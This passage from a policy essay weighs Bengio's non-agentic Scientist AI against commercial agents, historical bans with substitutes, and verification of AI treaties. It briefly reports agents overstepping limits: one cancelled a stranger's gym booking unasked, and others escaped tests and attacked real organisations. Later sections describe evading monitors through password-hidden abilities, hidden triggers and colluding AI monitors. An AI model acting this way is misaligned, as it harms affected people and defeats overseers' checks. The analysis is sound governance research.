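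This argument is weaker than it seems, because the predictor can learn from the results of actions without acting itself. Its data would include the results of many trials that people have already run, and records of other agents' actions and what followed. People or a scaffold could also run new experiments for it. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to search databases and run programs on the predictor's behalf, provided that training never rewards the predictor for influencing the world.

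The loss of practice is a more serious problem. An agent trained by reinforcement learning attempts a task many times and learns from its own mistakes. A system that learns only from other people's attempts may reach situations that those attempts never covered. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading to an unfamiliar situation, 63% of attempts will reach one within 100 steps. Recent history supports the critics here. Wiblin pointed out that models a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become competent agents.

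Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to include the system's own attempts in the data for a later round of training, as ordinary records of what happened. The system would then learn from its mistakes, but only after each new round, while its rivals learned continuously. A developer under commercial pressure would want more frequent rounds. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the system on its own actions, with feedback about their effects, would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that the design is meant to avoid. Frequent rounds would not necessarily do this, since the records need not reward anything, but it would be harder to make sure that they didn't. The developer might therefore be able to narrow the gap with rivals only by weakening the argument that the system is safe.

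The size of g therefore probably depends on the task. It could be small or even negative for forecasting, scientific advice and checking other systems. The critics' case seems stronger for long computer tasks, which customers were eager to buy AI for in 2026, and nobody had evidence from a trained Scientist AI to answer it.

Some customers may pay for reliability even if the safe system is less capable. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that banks and the armed forces might be early buyers, because an agent's mistakes can be very expensive for them. Ordinary customers have begun to see such mistakes too. *AI Safety* describes an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. Without being asked to, the agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front, and then could not restore it.

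However, buyers mostly pay to avoid failures they notice, and ordinary agents may become better at avoiding those. Among the Claude models that broke into real organisations during security tests in 2026, an older one continued after identifying its target as probably real, while a newer one stopped. If customers are satisfied with such improvements, they will have little reason to pay extra for protection against a rare catastrophe that would hurt everyone, including buyers of the safer product.

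### How safety practices spread

A demonstration can change what developers do by showing them that the safe choice means giving up less than they thought. Developers may also accept a sacrifice because a norm leads them to expect that others will accept it too. Both have happened in the AI industry, but the examples of developers holding back at a sacrifice are much weaker.

The most successful example of a safety technique spreading by demonstration is training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it in 2017, partly to make AI follow human wishes. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. Other chatbot developers quickly adopted the technique. In the model's terms, g was negative, so nobody had to give anything up. Bengio and colleagues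 now consider this kind of training a source of hidden goals, so its success also shows that companies can rush to adopt a technique for its commercial value before anyone knows whether it is safe in the long run.

A norm can help when g is larger than c, if the developers meet repeatedly. Suppose that they choose what to build every year, and that each stays safe for as long as the other does. With g at 3 and c at 1, a developer that breaks the pattern gets 7 instead of 5 in the first year, a gain of 2. After that both build risky systems, and it loses 2 every year. If w is the value it puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar today, staying safe is worthwhile when

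w > (g − c) / (g + c)

Here w must exceed 0.5. If a better safe system reduces g to 1.5, w only has to exceed 0.2, so a demonstration could strengthen a norm even if it could not win developers over by itself. The norm still requires developers to see what their rivals are building and to care about later years. A company that expects the race to end soon with a single winner has little reason to care about them.

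Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread from one developer to others. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the next May. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and about a dozen had done so by the end of 2025. Governments organised the summit, so the companies were not purely imitating each other.

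Disclosure of accidents may have spread in a similar way. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Safety* recounts that Anthropic later reviewed its own past tests and disclosed the three incidents it found. OpenAI's report probably encouraged this, although the order of events does not prove it.

Frameworks and disclosures take staff time and cause a company some embarrassment, but these are small burdens compared with holding back an AI model. Developers kept the freedom to avoid larger burdens. Their frameworks let them relax safeguards if rivals do, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The model predicts this behavior when g is larger than c and developers doubt that their rivals will hold back.

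Microsoft may provide a better test. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability and finishing a task. A model that follows the code must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would make it less useful to some customers. THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. If Microsoft trains its models this way and keeps its customers, rivals will learn that the commercial disadvantage is smaller than they feared.

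## What safer substitutes did for earlier bans on hazardous technologies

Bengio expects governments to limit agents more readily once a safe alternative exists. We can test that expectation against earlier bans on hazardous technologies, only some of which came with a substitute, a safer product or method that can do many of the same jobs. In each case, it matters when the substitute appeared, who owned it, and how well it competed, as well as how many producers there were, how anyone checked compliance, and what violators did.

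### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable gases that were once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

The American company DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). In the late 1970s the United States banned most CFC sprays, for which cheap replacements such as pumps already existed. Most European governments did not follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because the United States acted alone, while European firms went on selling.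 People who raise the objection to Scientist AI predict this kind of shift, but the restraint still did some good. World production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, as DuPont noted in a policy statement of September 1986, although by the time of that statement production had returned to its old level.

Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a new gas to replace CFCs. DuPont had found several candidates by 1980 but soon stopped working on them. They would have cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no regulation was expected. In 1986 the company said that neither the market nor regulators had given anyone a reason to commercialise them, and that with the right incentives they could be on sale in roughly five years.

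The same statement announced that DuPont would support a worldwide limit on CFCs. British scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and American regulators were threatening to act. Maxwell and Briscoe also point to a commercial motive. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large firms could make them. Customers would hardly notice the increase, because replacing $2 worth of CFCs in a $600 refrigerator with a gas at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%.

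DuPont wanted a rule that also bound its European competitors. It told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile history by Greenpeace. European producers suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty so that it could profit from a secret breakthrough.

In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. Six months after the agreement, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

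### Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

Many accounts treat the substitutes as the cause of the treaty. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, argues that DuPont backed regulation because of a business opportunity that only substitutes made possible. It notes that DuPont had identified HFC-134a, the leading candidate, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion from theory. In his model, a large group of countries will join a treaty only if joining costs them little, because they cannot be forced to stay. The treaty then achieves little beyond what they would have done anyway.

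Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the treaty had instead produced the substitutes. She counted the scientific articles and American patents that mentioned each of 14 molecules every year. Experts of the time considered these molecules the best replacements for CFCs. Because chemists might have been patenting more of everything after 1987, she compared the 14 with 28 industrial chemicals that had no connection with ozone and whose counts had followed a similar trend before 1987. Her estimate of the treaty's effect is the growth in mentions of the first group minus the growth in mentions of the second.

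Before the treaty, the average candidate molecule appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. For articles the increase was over 500%. These figures count a document once for each of the molecules it mentions. When Dugoua counted each document only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other chemicals, the increases were about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

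Dugoua found that monthly patent counts climbed gradually after governments signed, with no sudden rush. This suggests that firms had not done the research earlier and kept it secret, since they would then have hurried to patent it before a competitor could. Of the 566 firms that patented work on the candidates after 1987, 87% had never done so before. Patents also rose for molecules with purely industrial uses that consumers never see, so public pressure was probably not the main cause.

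The study cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events. Its estimate includes the effects of later amendments and national laws. In March 1988 scientists also established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, which might have led firms to expect strict rules even without a treaty. But the study is good evidence that firms did not already have finished substitutes. In March 1988 company officials still put substitutes for the main uses at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

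The two accounts are compatible because in 1987 chemists knew which molecules to try, but nobody had finished the toxicity tests, built the factories or redesigned the equipment. DuPont was willing to accept a limit because these candidates existed, and the limit made it worthwhile for DuPont and its competitors to finish the work. Cheaper substitutes then made a complete ban acceptable.

Dugoua argues that Barrett's model holds costs fixed and so misses how a treaty that looks unambitious can make a later one possible. Suppose governments will accept any cut that costs up to $10 a tonne, and that the first half of emissions costs $5 a tonne to remove and the second half $20. They will agree to remove only the first half. If doing so lowers the cost of the second half to $8, they will agree to remove that too a few years later.

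### Illegal CFCs and harmful replacements

Countries report their own CFC production under the protocol, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, even though all reported production had ended by 2010. A second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

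These foam makers had a legal substitute and still preferred the banned gas. Nobody reported the increase for about six years, even though the evidence was in the atmosphere. The delay did limited harm because the extra emissions were only a few per cent of those in the late 1980s.

Other violations were open. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. Foreign donors paid it to close its CFC plants, and it closed them by the end of 2000.

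The replacements also caused harm. The first generation, HCFCs, still contained some chlorine and so damaged ozone. The next, HFCs, contained none but warmed the climate. A tonne of HFC-134a causes about 1,400 times as much warming over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments have had to restrict both (*Instantaneous Clear Sky Radiative Forcings of Halogenated Gases*, 2023). They agreed to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which took effect in January 2019. Chemists are now looking for substitutes for HFCs, for example in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025).

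The switch was still a great improvement. In many refrigerators, HFC-134a replaced CFC-12, which destroys ozone and warms the climate roughly seven times as much per tonne.

### White phosphorus matches

In the nineteenth century, most matches that lit on any rough surface contained white phosphorus. Its fumes could destroy match workers' jawbones, a disease known as phossy jaw. One substitute, the safety match, went on sale in the 1850s. It used harmless red phosphorus but lit only on a prepared strip. A second came in 1898, when two French government chemists, Sévène and Cahen, found that phosphorus sesquisulfide made a harmless match that would light anywhere, according to *The Match*, a collectors' history.

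A few governments banned white phosphorus before the better match was available, including Finland in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, according to Fischer. Elsewhere, the safety match made little headway. Wood (1902), in *Report on the Manufacture of Matches*, found that British consumers wanted a match they could strike anywhere, and that attempts to persuade them otherwise had largely failed. British factories used 60 tons of white phosphorus a year and less than four tons of red.

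France had a state monopoly on matches, so a single decision could change the whole industry. In 1895 its experts rejected the existing substitutes. One tended to light with a small pop and another was hard to light, according to Gordon in *Union Struggle 1896–1898*. Officials also feared that a ban would be expensive while smugglers were still selling illegal matches. The monopoly gave up white phosphorus in 1898, the year sesquisulfide was found to work as a replacement. *Phossy jaw and the French match workers* (1989) credits the change to the match workers' unions, which had campaigned for years. The new match presumably made their demand much easier to grant.

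In Britain, regulation seems to have encouraged the search for a substitute. Wood noted that manufacturers managed to make a harmless strike-anywhere match only after the government imposed strict rules on factories that used white phosphorus. He still opposed a ban unless other countries joined, because Britain might lose its match exports to the tropics.

Seven European countries signed a treaty in Berne in September 1906 that banned making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. It took effect for six of them in January 1912, according to the entry *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Britain joined in 1908, but Sweden and Japan, both major exporters, joined only in 1920 and 1921. Each member's ban protected its own workers, so the treaty was useful long before everybody had signed it.

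The United States did not join. John Andrews investigated its match factories for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910) and quickly found records of more than 100 cases of the disease. The country had only 16 match factories, and many of their owners would gladly have switched to a harmless match. But it cost slightly more to make, and competition was so intense that no owner could afford to switch alone. Moss (1994) writes in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* that no state wanted to act first either, for fear of driving the industry elsewhere.

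Another obstacle was that the Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the sesquisulfide match, so a ban would have made its competitors dependent on it. Diamond first offered them licences. A representative of the smaller firms told Congress that they had accepted "through fear of impending legislation". Diamond then transferred the patent to trustees and, after President Taft publicly asked it to, gave it up on 28 January 1911, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). Taft had already asked Congress for a heavy tax, arguing that manufacturers could make matches from harmless materials, in a message reprinted in *The Phosphorus Match* (1911).

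In April 1912, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), which set a tax of two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches then sold for about five cents, so the tax on it was 10 to 20 cents, or two to four times the price. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty L was far larger than the gap g. Factories had to register and put a stamp on every packet, and importers needed a certificate from the foreign government. A manufacturer who evaded the tax could lose the factory and spend up to three years in prison.

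European governments had already tried milder rules, including ventilation, dental inspections, shorter hours and mouthwash, but workers kept falling ill, according to *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926). Inspectors also depended partly on employers to report cases. One British firm was taken to court for concealing one, according to The National Archives' *The Match Girls Strike*. Ward wrote the paper because the disease had come back. The American law covered only matches, and people who made fireworks or the phosphorus itself were losing their jaws.

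### Fuel for research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for scientific experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many once ran on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are the fissile isotope uranium-235. Uranium enriched to around 90% is suitable for a bomb. In 1978 the United States started a programme to design reactor fuel enriched to less than 20%, which is very hard to turn into a weapon.

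The new fuel was enriched to 19.75% instead of 93%, so it had to hold about 4.7 times as much uranium in the same space to provide the same amount of uranium-235. In 1988, American regulators approved a fuel dense enough for most reactors.

The government also tied its restrictions to progress on the substitute fuel. Under a 1986 rule, American research reactors had to convert once suitable fuel existed and federal money was available to pay for the conversion. A 1992 law allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to foreign reactors that could not yet use the new fuel and had promised to convert when they could. The United States could insist on this because it was one of few suppliers. By the early 2020s, operators around the world had converted or closed more than a hundred reactors and isotope plants. International inspectors could check the results by weighing and sampling the uranium.

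The programme worked less well for reactors that needed the highest performance. Several of the most powerful American ones had still not converted in the mid-2020s because no suitable fuel was available. In Germany, technology designed to make reactors safer helped build a better version of the hazardous kind. The designers of a reactor near Munich used the dense type of fuel developed for conversion, but with highly enriched uranium, which gave them a small and very powerful core. The United States objected and refused to supply the uranium, so Germany turned to Russia, and the reactor started up in 2004.

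### A ban without a substitute

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. No safer product replaced them, though nuclear weapons were a kind of substitute for the United States. President Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little use for it in a country that had nuclear weapons.

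The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support.

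Nixon saw biological weapons as redundant, but the Soviet Union did not, even though it also had plenty of nuclear weapons. Whether something counts as a substitute depends on what the user wants from the original.

### What the cases suggest for Scientist AI

| | CFCs | Matches | Reactor fuel | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the substitute appeared | Candidates before the treaty, most products after it | Safety match in the 1850s, sesquisulfide in 1898 | Alongside the restrictions | Never |
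| Who owned it | A few chemical companies | Patent holders, until Diamond gave up its patent | Mainly a US government programme | – |
| How well it competed | Much dearer, but a small part of the final price | Slightly dearer | Well, except in the most powerful reactors | – |
| Producers | Fewer than six large ones | 16 US factories | A few uranium suppliers | Governments |
| Checks | National reports, trade rules, air samples | Tax stamps and factory inspections | Inspectors who measure uranium | Almost none |
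| Evasion | Illegal CFC-11 | Disease moved to fireworks | New reactor supplied by Russia | Large secret programme |

Governments can ban a technology without a good substitute, as Finland, Denmark and the signatories of the Biological Weapons Convention did. A substitute can also exist for years with little effect. DuPont put its candidates aside when regulation looked unlikely, and most British smokers ignored the safety match. These examples count against the hope that rivals will adopt a safe design just because someone has shown that it works. They give more support to Bengio's other claim, that a safe design makes rules easier to pass. Taft cited the harmless match in arguing for the tax, and DuPont supported a treaty once it expected to have a substitute to sell.

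The ozone case also suggests that LawZero would not need a finished product. In 1987 the substitute refrigerants were promising but untested at scale and years from the market, about as far along as a small, honest predictor would be. That was enough for governments to agree on a modest but binding limit, which gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes. Governments could likewise begin with uses for which a predictor or a guardrail already works well, and extend the rules as the technology improves. They could also follow the reactor rules, under which the obligation is already law but takes effect when the substitute is ready. Waiting for a full-sized Scientist AI before passing any law would be a mistake, because companies have little reason to finish one until they expect such a law.

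DuPont's support will be hard to reproduce. CFCs were a small and barely profitable part of its business, and it expected to win the market for their replacements. Agents are what the leading AI companies most want to sell, and none of them owns a safe substitute. A company that had fallen behind might see an advantage in new rules, as DuPont did. Ownership of the design could also matter, since Diamond's patent made a ban look like a gift to one company. LawZero would therefore help its cause by letting everyone use its methods.

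LawZero's advice-only predictor resembles the safety match, which was harmless but lacked the feature people wanted. The agent that LawZero hopes to build on top of this predictor would be like a safe strike-anywhere match. If AI follows the history of matches, the agent would do far more than the predictor to make a ban acceptable, but it is also much further from completion.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the best-known cases are mostly successes. Historians write less about substitutes that failed.

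### Where the analogy fails

Partial compliance helped a great deal in most of these cases. If nine-tenths of CFC producers stop, emissions fall by roughly nine-tenths. But a single builder of agents may be enough to create the danger. If 45 of 50 possible builders comply with a ban, and each of the other five independently has a 50% chance of building a dangerous agent, the chance that at least one does is about 97%.

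Mistakes in protecting the ozone layer were also easier to correct than mistakes with AI agents may be, because a rogue agent might leave no time to negotiate a second treaty. Ozone loss was gradual and measurable, so governments could start with a 50% cut in CFCs, learn that it was inadequate, and tighten it three years later. They could also replace HFCs when those turned out to be harmful.

Inspectors enforcing earlier bans had something physical to look for. CFCs and matches were made in factories, and uranium is heavy and radioactive. Training a frontier model also takes a large, visible data centre, but the finished model is a file, and running it doesn't release a gas that a monitoring station in another country can detect. Old refrigerators leaked CFCs for decades after the ban, but each new refrigerator had to be manufactured, whereas anyone with an open-weight model can copy it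 as many times as they like.

A safe AI might be turned to the kind of use it was meant to replace, as the dense reactor fuel was. Someone could build a dangerous agent around a good predictor by adding code that acts on its answers, and unlike misusing the fuel, this would not require a supply of uranium. HFCs had side effects, but nobody could turn them back into CFCs so easily.

The largest difference between earlier bans and a ban on AI agents is in what a country risks by complying while others cheat. A neighbour that kept its CFC refrigerators gained slightly cheaper refrigeration and no power over anyone. A rival that secretly kept its agents might gain a decisive military or economic advantage. Suppose a country gains 10 from joining a ban if its rival complies and loses K if the rival secretly cheats. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of secret cheating is below 10 / (10 +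 K). With refrigerators, K might be 1, and joining is worthwhile even if cheating is 90% likely. With agents, K might be 1,000, and the chance has to be below 1%. A substitute could lower the chance by making cheating less tempting, but probably not to below 1% unless the country can also monitor its rival.

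## Using a non-agentic predictor to verify and enforce limits on agents

A country that accepts limits on agents will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to them. In the simplest treaty Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, countries would promise to build advanced AI only by safe methods such as Scientist AI, to share the benefits, and not to use it to dominate one another. A predictor might help inspectors verify these promises by analysing the evidence they collect. Predictors also make inspection harder, because if a treaty permits large predictors but forbids large agents, inspectors must be able to tell them apart.

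### What an inspector has to establish

An inspector would have to find out whether a data centre has done a large training run, whether it trained an agent, and whether anyone is now running a permitted model as an agent. Counting chips helps establish only the size of the run.

The number of chips, their speed and the time available limit how many operations a training run can have used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, relies on this. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴. A site the size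 of Horinger would take under nine hours. So if inspectors know where the chips are, they know who could have carried out a large run. Measuring the traffic between chips can help show whether one happened, because training moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does.

None of this shows what kind of model the run trained. Scientist AI differs from other models only in its training objective and data format, so a power meter would probably give much the same reading for a predictor as for the first stage of training an agent. Developers then turn a model into a capable agent largely through reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to run the model on tasks, and from outside this can look like serving customers. Inspectors therefore have to see the code and the data to tell whether a developer is training a predictor or an agent.

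Even a genuine predictor can become part of an agent, since a scaffold can use its answers to choose actions. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so examining them cannot reveal it. Inspectors would have to monitor every running copy. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest securing a model's parameters so that they cannot leave the data centre, and closely monitoring that data centre. Under such a regime, LawZero could still publish its methods, but nobody could publish the parameters of a powerful predictor.

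A ban on all large training runs would be much easier to check, but it would probably ban a full-sized Scientist AI too. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computing as the draft treaty's upper threshold, and Bengio expects the agent he wants to build on the predictor to need as much computing as the leading models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept such losses because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. Governments that want an exception for Scientist AI would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

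Nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

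### Which methods are ready

Inspectors could begin by checking chips almost immediately. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research describes how they would visit data centres, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons perhaps the closest precedent, since it combined detailed technical limits with elaborate checks.

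Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and a government that extracts the key can answer from somewhere other than the chip's location.

Methods for seeing what the chips do are less advanced. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that nobody could yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres. It estimated that a crash programme could cover a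 few important sites in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense effort.

| Method | Readiness | Could it tell an agent's training from a predictor's? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Almost immediate | No |
| Security features inside chips that record their work | Some exist, but may not withstand a government's attack | Yes, if the records are genuine |
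| Devices that record traffic between chips | Perhaps months to build, longer to install widely | Possibly, after detailed analysis |
| Power meters, plus re-running samples of declared work | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust | Yes for the re-run samples, not from power alone |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Yes, if someone who knows is willing to talk |
| National intelligence | Available now | Sometimes |

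New security features inside chips are hard to verify. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a country would find it hard to rule out a hidden function in a rival's design. Separate devices can instead use older, simpler chips that both sides build or test together.

Inspectors can audit a site's chip use by combining power meters with re-run samples. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner declares jobs that account for 6.9 million. Inspectors pick 1% of the declared segments at random and run them again. If the owner has faked 300 segments, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one. The 300,000 undeclared chip-hours would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations, which is below the draft treaty's upper threshold. But three sites with the same gap could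 together exceed it, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across a country.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that somebody reports it. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. A government can make a report less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening them, and AI that does more of the research reduces the number of people who have to know. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to show their evidence to anyone else.

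Progress in algorithms weakens every limit based on chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years, less than one chip could do what once took 16. They would therefore also restrict some AI research. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions would be the most intrusive part of their treaty and the hardest to verify.

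Inspections also depend on access to large, fixed sites. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years of serious work, because armies will not let rivals examine those weapons. A national regulator can inspect companies more easily, because they are less able to resist and less willing to break the law.

### Looking inside a run without taking its secrets

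Developers and governments will not hand their code to a rival's inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose getting around this with cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from a file. Changing the file changes the string, but nobody can work out the file from the string.

While a model is training, trusted hardware produces a commitment string for each piece of code and data. The developer keeps the files and gives the inspectors only the strings. Later, the developer loads the files into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. A program there checks that the files match the strings, runs the agreed tests, and releases only the results.

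For Scientist AI, those tests could check the training recipe. The draft treaty would restrict monitored training runs to approved methods, and LawZero's method might qualify. Inspectors would check that all the text was labeled correctly, that the training objective measured only fit to past data, and that no reinforcement learning followed. This is more practical than proving that a finished model has no goals, and it suits LawZero's safety argument, which rests on how the predictor was trained. Developers of agents could not offer a comparable recipe in 2026.

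Testing only the finished model would be a much weaker check. Harack and colleagues describe a model that hides most of its abilities unless the user enters a password, so it would appear harmless in every test that lacked the password. They are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would always find such a trick.

Tests can also be used for spying. An inspector could check whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so learn which patterns would deceive it. The country under inspection will therefore want to examine the tests first, and may then learn how to pass them.

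### What a calibrated predictor could add

Inspectors would have chip records, power readings, shipping documents, job advertisements and rumours, few of which would prove anything alone. A predictor could combine them into a probability that a particular run broke the rules. If the predictor is calibrated, about one in ten of the statements it gives a 10% probability will be true.

Calibration matters because violations are likely to be rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training runs break the rules, and that a test catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs. It flags 9.5 violations and 99.9 innocent runs on average, or about 109 runs in all. Only 9% of the alarms are real. In general, if r is the share of runs that are violations, s the share of violations that the test catches, and f the share of innocent runs that it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is

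s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

| Test | Violations flagged | Innocent runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| Two independent tests like the one in the top row, both of which must flag the run | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |

An official who hears that a test is "95% accurate" may treat an alarm as near proof of guilt. A calibrated predictor would put the probability of guilt at 9% and could identify which further evidence would change it most. Inspectors could then visit only the most suspicious sites. Combining two tests works well only if they make different mistakes. If an unusual but lawful job triggers a false alarm in both, the second test adds little, and a good predictor should account for this.

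Inspectors would need evidence that the predictor is as accurate as its makers claim. If it examined 3,000 innocent runs without a false alarm, they could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. Its ability to catch violations is harder to measure because there are few known examples. Teams could stage violations, but catching 19 out of 20 would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 75%. Real violators would also study the inspectors and disguise their runs.

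The predictor also cannot make up for evidence that nobody collected. If a country trains an agent on unrecorded chips at a secret site, the predictor might detect unexplained electricity use, but it would have no code or data to analyse. Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, but a hidden training run emits nothing so distinctive. More and better inspections would probably strengthen a treaty more than a better model for interpreting their results.

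### Whether both sides could trust the inspecting model

AI might be most useful as an inspector that can read secrets without revealing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI could examine code inside a rival's data centre and report only whether the code complies, whereas a human inspector would remember what was in it.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an arrangement requires. Its first example is two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a question, the form of the inputs, and the two permitted answers, "first" and "second". Cryptography can solve this problem without a model, but it cannot handle a loosely defined question about a large body of unstructured information. Whether some code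 trains an agent could easily be such a question.

The model must keep no memory of what it has read, the environment must release only the agreed answer, and everyone must trust the model to judge correctly. Shumailov and colleagues said in January 2025 that developers could only partly meet these conditions. For instance, the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 did not keep data in the chip's memory confidential, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. Although a yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, a thousand well-chosen questions could leak a thousand bits.

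This scheme does not require Scientist AI. Shumailov and colleagues use Google's Gemma, an ordinary open-weight model, as their example. Such a model could already compare code with an approved recipe or flag suspicious passages for people to examine. Governments could therefore begin experimenting before LawZero finishes any of its work.

A predictor without goals would be a more honest monitor because it would have no reason to approve a violation, whereas a language model with hidden goals might do so, perhaps to protect another AI. Bengio compares an untrustworthy AI monitor to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. The predictor's honesty matters most for judgements that people cannot check themselves. An ordinary language model is enough if a human can settle every disputed case by reading a page of code.

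However, even a perfect design would not show China that an American-built inspector is honest. China would want to know who chose the training data, whether somebody had added a hidden trigger, and whether the model running in the data centre is the one it examined. LawZero's safety argument is about harmful goals that arise by accident in training, and does not cover a government deliberately altering the model.

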